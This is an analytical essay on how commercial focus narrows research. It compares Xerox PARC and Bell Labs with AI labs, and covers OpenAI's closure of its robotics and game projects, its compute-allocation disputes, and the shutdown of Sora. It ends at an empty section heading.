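Xerox founded PARC in 1970 and gave its researchers generous budgets and few restrictions. In 1973 they built the Alto, an experimental personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. They also developed the laser printer, Ethernet for linking computers, and forerunners of Microsoft Word and of PostScript, a language that tells printers how to draw a page. The popular story, in which PARC's researchers invented the personal computer and Xerox's managers were too focused on photocopiers to notice, is close to the truth about the researchers.

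*The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) explains what Xerox did with these inventions by looking at how it had made its money. Its first great success, the 914 copier of 1959, cost about $2,000 to make, while ordinary office copiers sold for about $300. After three large companies declined to market it, Xerox leased it for $95 a month, including 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each extra copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day. In a month with 20 working days, that would bring in about $1,600 per machine, enough to cover its manufacturing cost in less than two months, before service and other expenses. Sales grew by 41% a year for a dozen years.

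Xerox's managers learned to favour expensive machines that produced many pages, and to sell complete systems to large organisations through their own sales force. The laser printer suited this approach well. Xerox began selling a high-speed version in 1977 and built a large, profitable business on it.

Xerox also tried to sell much of what PARC had learned from the Alto. In 1981 it launched the Star, an office workstation. But it sold the Star the way it sold copiers, as part of a complete system that worked only with Xerox's own technology. One workstation cost $16,995, and a system for three users cost more than $100,000. IBM introduced its personal computer the same year, and a large market grew for the parts and programs that other companies made for it.

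Xerox had a reason even for the decision that looks most foolish, licensing its four Ethernet patents for $1,000. The licence went to Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, who left PARC in 1979 to found a company called 3Com. Xerox wanted Ethernet to become a common standard so that it could connect its printers to the Digital Equipment Corporation computers it used heavily. The licence served that purpose, but Xerox's managers seem to have given little thought to what else Ethernet might be worth.

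Chesbrough had surveyed 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's laboratories over about 20 years. He and Rosenbloom examined six of them closely, and in three of the four successes the founders had to abandon their first plans or move away from Xerox's way of selling:

- **3Com** planned to use its own sales force, but succeeded by selling network cards for IBM personal computers through independent dealers.
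- **Adobe**, whose founders had argued with Xerox for over a year about making their printing language an open standard, meant to sell complete publishing systems. Steve Jobs of Apple persuaded them to license only the software.
- **SynOptics** set out to run Ethernet over optical fibre, then discovered that it could use the copper wiring that IBM's customers already had.

The fourth success, Documentum, sold document management software, at first largely through Xerox's sales channels. The two failures changed their approach very little. Metaphor sold complete systems for searching company databases, much as Xerox would have done, and IBM bought it in 1991 for less than its investors had put in. LiveWorks lost tens of millions of dollars on an electronic whiteboard before it closed in 1997.

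By June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at about $13 billion. These figures overstate the missed opportunity, because technology shares were close to the peak of a boom and 3Com and Adobe had spent well over a decade developing products that Xerox had never owned. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom doubt that Xerox, with its habit of selling complete systems, would have found the same markets. Their evidence can't settle the point, because they chose the six companies to illustrate different approaches, not to represent all 35, and because a good business plan is easier to recognise after it has worked.

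Still, Xerox could have profited without building the products itself. It owned more than 30% of Documentum when that company went public in 1996 and ended its first day of trading worth $323 million. A 30% stake in Adobe would have been worth about $4.5 billion in June 2000, a third of Xerox's own value. The better criticism of Xerox is that it was too slow to start investing in the companies its researchers founded. Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary in 2002 and donated it to the research institute SRI International in 2023.

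PARC's story suggests that a company with a narrow way of making money may get little from a broad laboratory. For the breadth of research, this matters more than the usual moral that companies should listen to their inventors. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom warn that a firm that repeatedly fails to profit from its inventions may cut back its research. On that view, a narrow business can narrow research years later, and the managers who make the cuts will be able to point to real losses.

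### The wider retreat from science

Bell Labs and PARC were unusual, but many other companies also retreated from science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) followed large American corporations from 1980 to 2006, using their financial records and data on their scientific papers, patents and acquisitions. Company scientists published less over time in a range of industries. The value firms appeared to gain from scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents held steady.

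Arora and colleagues concluded that greater secrecy and other changes in publishing habits were unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in companies' papers. Companies still drew on science for their inventions and wanted its results as much as before, but they were less willing to do the research themselves. This doesn't prove that the falling value of research caused the cuts, because a firm that loses its scientists may also get worse at profiting from science.

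Competition is one possible explanation for the decline. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi linked it to globalisation, which exposed American companies to more foreign rivals. Bell's physicists lost ground after AT&T lost its monopoly, and Xerox faced Kodak, IBM and Japanese manufacturers once regulators had forced it to license its copier patents. But competition doesn't reduce every kind of research. After the Bell break-up was announced, other telecommunications companies raised their research and development spending from about 4% of sales to 6%.

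The same version also linked the decline to companies narrowing their range of businesses. Bell's history supports this explanation particularly well, because its research moved towards telecommunications after 1956 even though its monopoly and budget were secure. Lucent's sales of its chip and fibre businesses had a similar effect 45 years later.

Companies may have felt able to withdraw from research because universities and start-ups had grown into another source of ideas, but society may still have lost something. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argue that corporate laboratories brought many disciplines together on a scale that universities and small firms can't fully match. Universities produced more science, but for a time companies turned it into products more slowly. Part of the reason, according to a passage from the paper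 quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Has the division of labor hindered knowledge integration and productivity growth?* (2019), is that university researchers tend to follow their curiosity, so others have to do more work to make the results useful.

The new arrangement can also work well. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, an overview of their research, Arora and Belenzon (2023) describe how scientists at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the basic research behind the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines. Start-ups including BioNTech and Moderna developed key parts of the technology, and Pfizer, an established company, handled testing, production and distribution for the vaccine it made with BioNTech. Government money also helped, so the example doesn't show that the market alone would have filled the gap.

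Shareholder pressure is probably the least complete of these explanations. AT&T was publicly traded throughout the best years of Bell Labs, as was Xerox when it founded PARC. Each company had a monopoly that protected its profits, so its managers could satisfy investors and still fund physics research. Once the monopolies ended, the same investors had more reason to object to that spending. Shareholder pressure may therefore matter mostly when combined with competition, which would help explain why research suffers after some companies go public and flourishes at others.

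### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The most important difference is that AI labs sell the results of their research almost directly. Bell's customers in 1960 had no other telephone company to choose and couldn't tell how well its physics research was going. An AI lab's customers can switch to a better model, so its managers have a commercial reason, which Lucent's managers lacked, to protect research spending.

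The AI labs are therefore unlikely to repeat the collapse that Bell Labs suffered after 1999, unless their revenue collapses too. But few customers would notice if a lab stopped research far from its main business, just as few of AT&T's would have noticed if Bell had stopped Tyson's work on galaxies. Bell after 1956 is a closer parallel, because the laboratory grew while its work moved towards the company's main business. A court order confined Bell to telecommunications, though, whereas AI labs are free to enter new businesses.

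AI labs also lack Bell's secure income. No regulator lets OpenAI or Anthropic add the cost of exploratory research to customers' bills, and both face strong rivals. Google comes closer to the old arrangement because its advertising business can pay for research that has little to do with advertising. If Google does keep more lines of research than its rivals, the reason could be that income rather than its range of products.

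Bell Labs' record is a poor guide to how managers behave when compute is scarce, because its physicists could run experiments without taking telephone lines away from customers.

AI labs resemble Xerox more closely. They have a successful business selling subscriptions and charging by use, and a discovery that improves a chatbot or coding tool can reach customers quickly. A discovery that needs a factory, a different sales force or ten years of clinical trials may look worthless to the same managers, as cheap computer networks did to managers at Xerox. A lab can avoid Xerox's mistake by taking shares in outside companies that develop such discoveries, as Xerox itself did with Documentum.

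Outsiders could also build on Bell's neglected inventions because its patents described them and the 1956 decree made those patents free to license. A similar order would do much less good today because AI labs rely more on secrecy, and other companies can't license methods they don't know about.

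## What happened to robotics and game research at the AI labs?

OpenAI closed its robotics team before it had a popular chatbot, and the co-founder who made the decision explained it at length. Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed a robotics subsidiary in 2023. Robotics at the AI labs revived within a few years, unlike basic physics at Bell Labs, which only declined.

### Why games and robots came first

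Before 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores, and adjusts itself to choose high-scoring actions more often. This can take millions of attempts. Games suit the method because they have built-in scores, researchers can run thousands of copies at once, and failures do no harm. Simulated robots have the same advantages, and researchers can then test whether the skills work on a real robot.

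DeepMind made its name with deep reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a program that learned to play old console games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls this a major achievement because nobody had to tell the program which features of the picture mattered. The program stored its past moves and practised on random samples of them. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) explains that learning from successive moments in order is unstable because they are so alike. The program tried seven games, beating earlier programs at six and an expert human player at three. By 2020, a later DeepMind program could play 57 Atari games well.

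In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Three years later DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, above 99.8% of ranked players. StarCraft was in some ways harder than Go, because players act in real time and can't see most of what their opponents are doing.

OpenAI began by building tools for the whole field. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a collection of tasks in a common format, with public scoreboards for comparing methods. That December, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) added a much larger collection and let a program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted to train a single program that could use its experience of some games to learn others quickly. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told MIT Technology Review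 that the same algorithm could then be useful in robotics and language.

After an hour's training, a simple program scored +17 at a fast version of Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored only −11. But only 100 of the 1,000 small web games in the first release came with a score that a program could learn from, and OpenAI acknowledged that the general program it wanted was far beyond the techniques of the time.

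### Ten months of Dota

OpenAI's largest game project was a program that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, explained the choice in *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent. He said researchers had been training simulated figures to walk for years, but the results didn't carry over to real robots. Some people devote their lives to Dota, he argued, so nobody could dismiss a program that beat them.

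OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota lasting about 45 minutes, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program learned by playing against itself, facing its latest version 80% of the time and older versions the rest. Training took ten months and, at its peak, used 1,536 AI chips to update the program, plus others to choose its moves.

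In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. The program then won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. The game was slightly simplified, with 17 of the 117 characters available, and engineers had written rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment. Twenty-nine teams beat the program at least once.

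Zaremba thought too much of the work had been specific to Dota. The more general lesson, which surprised the team, was that existing learning methods worked extremely well when given enough compute. Before the project, some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

In October 2019 OpenAI used similar methods to teach a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand had to learn only how to turn them without dropping the cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program was trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

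No simulation matches reality exactly, and a program that learns the quirks of one will fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore varied the simulated cube's size and weight, and even the strength of gravity. As the program improved, the training system automatically widened the range of conditions. The program had to learn to adapt to different conditions, and it could then adapt to the real world in the same way.

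They tested each version of the program ten times on the real hand.

| How the program trained | How it tracked the cube's faces | Success at half a scramble (about 15 turns) | Success at a full scramble (26 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, conditions varied by hand | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Two weeks, conditions varied automatically | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Months, conditions varied automatically | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
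| Months, with the widest range of conditions | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same program | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The best program completed the full scramble twice in ten attempts. With so few trials, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The full scramble was unusually hard, since almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 turns. The hand also coped with conditions that were not in its training, such as a rubber glove, fingers tied together and prods from a toy giraffe.

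Working with a real robot was slow. Cables and tendons wore out, and each test took a person's time. A program from the team's earlier work had turned a block to the right position about 19 times in a row on average, but it managed only four when the team reran it. Akkaya and colleagues suspected the changes they had since made to the hand and the simulation. Game researchers rarely have this problem because games such as Dota are software and don't wear out.

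### Two closures

Zaremba ran the robotics team, and in the 2021 interview he mentioned that he had disbanded it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reported the news that July. He gave several reasons:

- **Data.** OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever data was plentiful, and robotics had too little of it.
- **Pre-training.** A language model acquires general abilities from huge amounts of text before it practises any particular task. Zaremba estimated that this made intelligence 100 times cheaper. The robotics team had hoped to go far with data its robots generated themselves, and had nothing comparable to train on first.
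- **Compute.** A model that understood video might have filled the gap, but it would have needed orders of magnitude more compute than a text model. It might also have been too slow to control a hand in real time.
- **Focus.** In its early days OpenAI started "all sorts of projects" because nobody knew what general intelligence would require. As its leaders became surer, they concentrated on fewer of them.

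Zaremba still believed in the team's approach. He said that he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company.

Alphabet closed its subsidiary Everyday Robots in February 2023, during budget cuts and a month after announcing about 12,000 job losses. It switched off more than 100 robots, some of which had cleaned tables in its cafeterias, according to *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* (Morris, 2023). Some of the subsidiary's technology and staff moved to robotics projects at Google Research, according to *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023), so part of the research continued.

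Game research ended less visibly. OpenAI stopped training OpenAI Five nine days after the match against OG. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a successor to Gym that other researchers later built. Game research, unlike robotics, had become less useful because it had succeeded. Once programs had beaten the world champions at Go and Dota, researchers had less to learn from beating them at another game.

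### Data, science or money?

Robotics researchers did face a shortage of data, because somebody had to produce every recorded robot movement, whereas text for language models already existed in enormous quantities. But companies can pay for data. When the interviewer asked how to build a successful robotics company, Zaremba suggested choosing a simple task with a large market, hiring many people to help record a million movements, and training a model on the recordings. OpenAI could have tried this itself. The lack of data made robotics expensive, but OpenAI declined to pay because its leaders thought the money, people and chips would achieve more elsewhere.

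Their scientific judgement has held up well. Language models improved much faster than robots over the next five years, and the best robot models now start with the kind of pre-training that Zaremba's team lacked. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep". He had wanted programs that could do something like an accountant's job and didn't see how games would lead to that.

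The Dota project was useful beyond games. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, later helped train ChatGPT from people's ratings of its answers. Putting language models first also didn't require closing robotics altogether. A lab with more researchers and chips could have kept a small robotics team, which would also have helped it follow other people's progress.

Evidence of commercial pressure is harder to find. News of the closure came 16 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't have caused it. But OpenAI already had investors, a partnership with Microsoft and paying users for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. Zaremba agreed that GPT-3 was a commercial product, though he described selling it as a low-stakes way to learn how to release more powerful systems. Several people from the robot-hand project, including Zaremba,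 later helped build Codex, a model that writes code and a predecessor of today's coding tools.

Zaremba said that the decision was best for the company, whose goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He didn't mention revenue. But language models looked like the best route to general intelligence and were also the easiest thing to sell, so both motives would have led to the same choice. Telling the motives apart would require a case where they conflicted, such as a promising line of research with no customers.

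Google's researchers faced the same shortage of robot data as OpenAI's and could see the same progress in language models, yet Google kept some robotics research going throughout. That suggests the science alone didn't force OpenAI's decision. Google also had far more money and many more products, and either may explain why it was able to wait. Its decision to close Everyday Robots was openly about cost, but it doesn't fit the idea that products crowd out research, because Alphabet shut the subsidiary whose robots were already doing useful work and kept some of the research. eMarketer's *Alphabet-subsidiary Everyday Robots powers down amid zealous budget cuts* reports that the subsidiary had already been using language models the previous August to help robots interpret people's requests.

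OpenAI most likely dropped robotics because language models offered more progress for the same people and chips. Commercial goals probably strengthened the case for that decision and made it harder to reverse, but the evidence doesn't show that they were the main reason.

### What came back

OpenAI has returned to robotics, though outsiders can see little of the work. Denain and Hutcheson found seven robotics jobs among its openings in March 2026, about 1% of the total.

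Google DeepMind has published much more. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid robot's whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). One model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, a second plans the task, and a third is a smaller version that runs on the robot. In a demonstration, a robot called Apollo 2 followed a single instruction to put away a watering can. It fetched the can from a table and bent down to put it in a bin on a low shelf. The model could also tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with Apollo's five-fingered hand, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

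*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), published on 10 November, introduced the next version, which the company called its most capable model for controlling robots. Google DeepMind's researchers tested it on more than 200 tasks. Its success rate at closing the lid of a toolbox rose to 93%, from 0% with the earlier model. It rose from 29% to 75% for taking a cup off a hook and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The company's headline figure, an improvement of 30–100% depending on the type of task, must be an average over groups of tasks, because some individual tasks improved by far more.

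The best-known result came from Mercedes-Benz car factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. According to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said that the model had needed only a few weeks of additional training and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line.

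This was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or whether they kept up with the production line, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% success rate refers to single brackets, a robot filling a container with ten brackets would get them all right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), assuming that its mistakes are independent. If it refers to whole containers, the robot is much closer to being useful. Even so, a robot doing a paid job on a working production line is a much greater achievement than OpenAI's robot hand, which worked on one puzzle in a laboratory cage and usually failed at the full version.

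### Is it the same research?

OpenAI trained its robot hand from scratch in simulation, whereas Google DeepMind built its newer robot models on Gemini, its main language model, which had already learned about objects and instructions from text and images. To teach Gemini Robotics 2 to move, Google DeepMind combined simulations with videos and recordings of people operating robots by remote control, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. This approach is close to the plan Zaremba outlined in 2021 and includes both the pre-training and the recorded movements that OpenAI had lacked.

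The purpose of robotics research has changed too. OpenAI's researchers used the robot hand to study how a program could learn in simulation and adapt to the real world, and they had no customers waiting for a machine that solved Rubik's Cubes. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told The Next Web that the aim was to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", which is a product that puts Gemini into a new market.

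By the measures set out earlier, Google DeepMind still has a separate line of research in robotics, though it is now much closer to the company's main research. Predicting text doesn't teach a machine to keep its balance while reaching into a bin, and Parada's team also has to make one model work on robots with different bodies and hands. A company that cared only about quick sales would probably have chosen something easier than humanoid robots.

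That closeness to language models leaves the field with fewer alternatives if the dominant method proves to have a serious flaw. OpenAI's robot hand was one such alternative because it was developed without language models. A robot that relies on Gemini to understand its instructions may inherit Gemini's weaknesses. In a factory, this matters less than whether the robot works, and the older approach hadn't produced a robot that worked there.

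Game research has changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, released in November 2025, uses Gemini to follow instructions in three-dimensional video games, including games it has never played. OpenAI hoped Universe would lead to roughly this kind of agent. The goal now is to carry skills from one virtual world to another, and eventually to robots, rather than to beat a champion. Universe also included browser tasks such as replying to an email or booking a flight. Several labs now sell agents that do such tasks, and these also depend on language models.

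Another Google DeepMind system, Genie 3, generates worlds that a person or program can explore, and researchers have tested SIMA 2 inside them. In the Atari years, DeepMind's researchers tested learning methods on games that other people had made, but with Genie they can create as many different games as they want. Zaremba closed his team because it lacked data, and generated worlds could supply some of that data if they become accurate enough to teach a robot about weight and friction.

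## How does OpenAI decide which research gets computing power?

A small group of executives at OpenAI decides which researchers get chips for their experiments. Outsiders know about these decisions mainly from current and former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and from executives who replied in public. Both groups have reasons to slant their accounts.

### Budgets, flex requests and credits

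In 2024, OpenAI's executives reassessed compute budgets every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chip time for projects that came up between budget meetings. Executives routinely refused such requests from the Superalignment team. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Kahn's sources were familiar with Superalignment, so they knew the system mainly through that team's experience.

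By early 2026, OpenAI researchers were applying to top executives for computing "credits" to start their projects, according to a February 2026 Financial Times investigation that The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, is one of the executives who decide which projects get computing power. Core Memory's podcast interview with him, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), describes a lab of 500 people with 300 research projects to rank, which is fewer than two people per project if each person works on only one.

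Ranking projects doesn't by itself mean that a lab is narrowing its research. Arrow thought it sensible to try many approaches and drop the weaker ones as evidence came in, and no lab can give 300 projects all the chips their researchers want. But frequent reviews can change a portfolio a great deal without anyone deciding to close a team.

Suppose a lab has 20 language-model projects and 20 projects on other subjects. Each project needs a new grant of computing power every quarter, and researchers give up on a project after one refusal. Executives approve 95% of the requests for language-model projects and 80% of the others.

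Language-model projects left after two years = 20 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 13

Other projects left after two years = 20 × 0.80⁸ ≈ 3

Language models' share of the projects has risen from half to four-fifths, although the executives approved most requests of both kinds. A real lab would also start new projects, but researchers who have seen their colleagues' requests rejected may not propose similar projects.

A grant that is too small can do similar damage. If a team needs 12 units of compute to test an idea properly and receives 4 a quarter, it can spread the test over nine months. By then the language models it has to beat will have improved, and the team will have gone through two reviews without results. The executives may then rank the project lower, even though their small grant helped cause the lack of results. A protected budget for exploratory work would reduce both problems, though it would also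 keep some bad projects going.

Researchers compete for chips with customers as well as with each other. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told investors in 2025 that the company was "massively compute constrained". Muppidi's *OpenAI to Spend $100 Billion on Backup Servers for AI Breakthroughs* reported that it regularly delayed new features and models, or deliberately ran some products more slowly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said in a video that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Brockman was partly making a case for more data centres, but both executives described a shortage that held back products as well as research.

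### The Financial Times investigation

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said that in the preceding months, researchers on other subjects were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. A former senior employee said that there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

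An unnamed source said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. This is the investigation's most direct evidence of narrowing but also its weakest, because it comes from only one person and the article doesn't identify the projects.

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. The code red probably sped up a change that had already begun, since some of the complaints covered the whole of the previous year.

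The employees mostly blamed competition. One described a "crazy, cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter, which pushed companies to do what they already knew would work. Bryan and Lemus's theory predicts this kind of crowding into quick results. But another person, who complained that original research had become difficult, said OpenAI was getting "really big gains" from improving its language models.

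The newspaper linked several departures to the shift, including those of Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy, and the economist Tom Cunningham. The departure most directly related to compute is that of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research.

### Tworek and continual learning

Tworek had worked at OpenAI for seven years and led its research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On 5 January 2026 he announced that he was leaving, saying he hoped to try "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He chose to study continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it learned before. Today's language models do most of their learning before release. Conversations with users don't normally change them, and further training on new material tends to make them worse at some of what they could already do.

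People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

Good scientific reasons support Pachocki's side. A language model can already use new information in its input, so longer inputs and stored notes may provide much of the benefit of continual learning without changing the model itself. Existing methods were also still improving quickly. And part of a chief scientist's job is to turn down some proposals, even from respected colleagues.

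Tworek's record counts in his favour, because he had worked on the reasoning approach known inside OpenAI as Q-Star and then Strawberry, which became the company's first reasoning model, o1. That history also shows OpenAI could support a new idea for years, at least when the idea concerned language models.

In an interview with Core Memory later in January, Tworek attributed the problem to more than one disagreement. He said he wanted to do risky fundamental research, but that this was no longer possible at a company that prioritized measures such as user growth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He thought all the major labs were building nearly identical technology and pushing their researchers towards short-term wins. He also believed continual learning was essential to artificial general intelligence, which he thought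 could arrive by 2029, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI didn't fund the work on the scale Tworek wanted, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the science. Commercial pressure is a better explanation for OpenAI's impatience than for any lack of interest in the subject. Customers would gladly pay for a coding agent that learned a company's software as it worked, but a lab that needs the best model every quarter has little time for a method that may take years.

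### What counts as foundational research?

Chen rejected the employees' account. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment", with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He added that releasing products improved the science by giving researchers faster feedback. OpenAI also argues that growth in its business pays for further research and safety work.

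Chen and the employees could both be right, depending on what "foundational" covers. A new way of training language models would presumably count, since it isn't tied to one product. So would the automated researcher, an AI system that could generate new ideas, which Chen described as the goal of OpenAI's long-term research. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already discussed it as the company's bigger bet. The employees were complaining about what happened to research outside language models, but OpenAI could devote all of its hundreds of projects to language models and still describe most of its research as foundational.

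Epoch AI's estimates of compute spending allow a rough check on the word "majority".

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | $6.8 billion | about $17 billion |
| Research and development | $5 billion (74%) | $9 billion (about 54%) |
| Final training of released models (part of the line above) | about $0.5 billion (7%) | no comparable figure |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion (26%) | at most about $8 billion (46%) |

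In 2024 about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development other than final training runs. Chen's claim would have been true that year if "foundational" covered nearly all of that work, including trial runs for the next language model. In 2025 the claim would have been borderline even on this broad definition. If final training again took a tenth of research and development spending, that work's share of compute spending fell to about 49%, even though research and development spending rose by 80%.

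The 2025 figures are rougher than those for 2024. The research figure is a projection, and the total is inferred from Epoch AI's remark that OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI also estimated that serving users cost $4 billion from August to December 2025, which is consistent with about $8 billion for the full year. The 2024 figures include projections for the last quarter and probably leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Chen was speaking in early 2026, and the balance may have changed again by then.

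These totals don't show how much compute went to subjects other than language models. Video is one of the few for which Epoch AI has any figure. It estimates that the final training run of Sora Turbo, an early version of OpenAI's video model Sora, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, compared with between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Sora Turbo might therefore have used anywhere from a fiftieth as much compute as GPT-4o to ten times as much, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave its video research very little compute in 2024 or a great deal.

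Job postings give limited evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Besides the low share of research jobs, Denain and Hutcheson found 15 openings in March 2026 for a consumer device that appears to include a camera, two for social products and one for a jobs platform. OpenAI was hiring for a wider range of products soon after employees had described its research as narrowing. In an earlier count, Lindsay found only seven research openings across OpenAI's ten named research teams, compared with 31 in product engineering. Lindsay thought the company had probably moved from research to selling the results, but also suggested that the teams might be full or might hire privately. Epoch AI now archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings every day, which will make later changes easier to follow, but the postings don't show whose requests for compute succeed.

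### What became of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 and an app for making and sharing videos on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described video models as critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. The app reached the top of Apple's US download chart but had fallen out of the top 100 by January 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026).

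On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, along with the service that let other developers use the model. OpenAI said that the company and its staff needed to focus, and Sora was using a great deal of compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app has been unavailable since 26 April. Disney withdrew from a partnership it had signed with OpenAI the previous December. In an internal memo, OpenAI also ruled out adding video to ChatGPT because it needed the chips more urgently for its core priorities, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*.

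Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other high-productivity uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI also scaled back its plans to handle shopping purchases. Brockman said in an interview that the company still had too little compute to support both of its remaining priorities, a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, according to Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*.

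The Sora app was a commercial product, so its closure is a poor example of commerce crowding out research. OpenAI dropped a product whose popularity had faded in favour of others it expected to earn more. In principle, the decision could even have freed chips for research. OpenAI kept image generation, which was already part of ChatGPT, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) that the Sora team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics", which means building models that predict how physical scenes change. That sounded like a move from a product back to exploratory research. But by October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described both the model and the app as cancelled, while Google and the AI company xAI continued with video.

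Bill Peebles, who had led the Sora research, left OpenAI and co-founded a start-up with the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. In September 2026 The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the company planned to train its own video models for filmmakers. The next month, *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* (Negi, 2026) reported that it was in talks with OpenAI to use and modify Sora. They had not announced a deal, and it was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that the start-up would need to make deep changes to it. A licence would let OpenAI benefit from Sora without using its own chips, much as Xerox gained from its stake in Documentum.

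A shortage of compute only partly explains the timing of Sora's closure. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending from 2025 to 2026, so a project could have kept the same budget with about a third of its former share. OpenAI closed Sora anyway because demand for its other products was also growing and executives expected to get more from using the same chips elsewhere.

### The second robotics team

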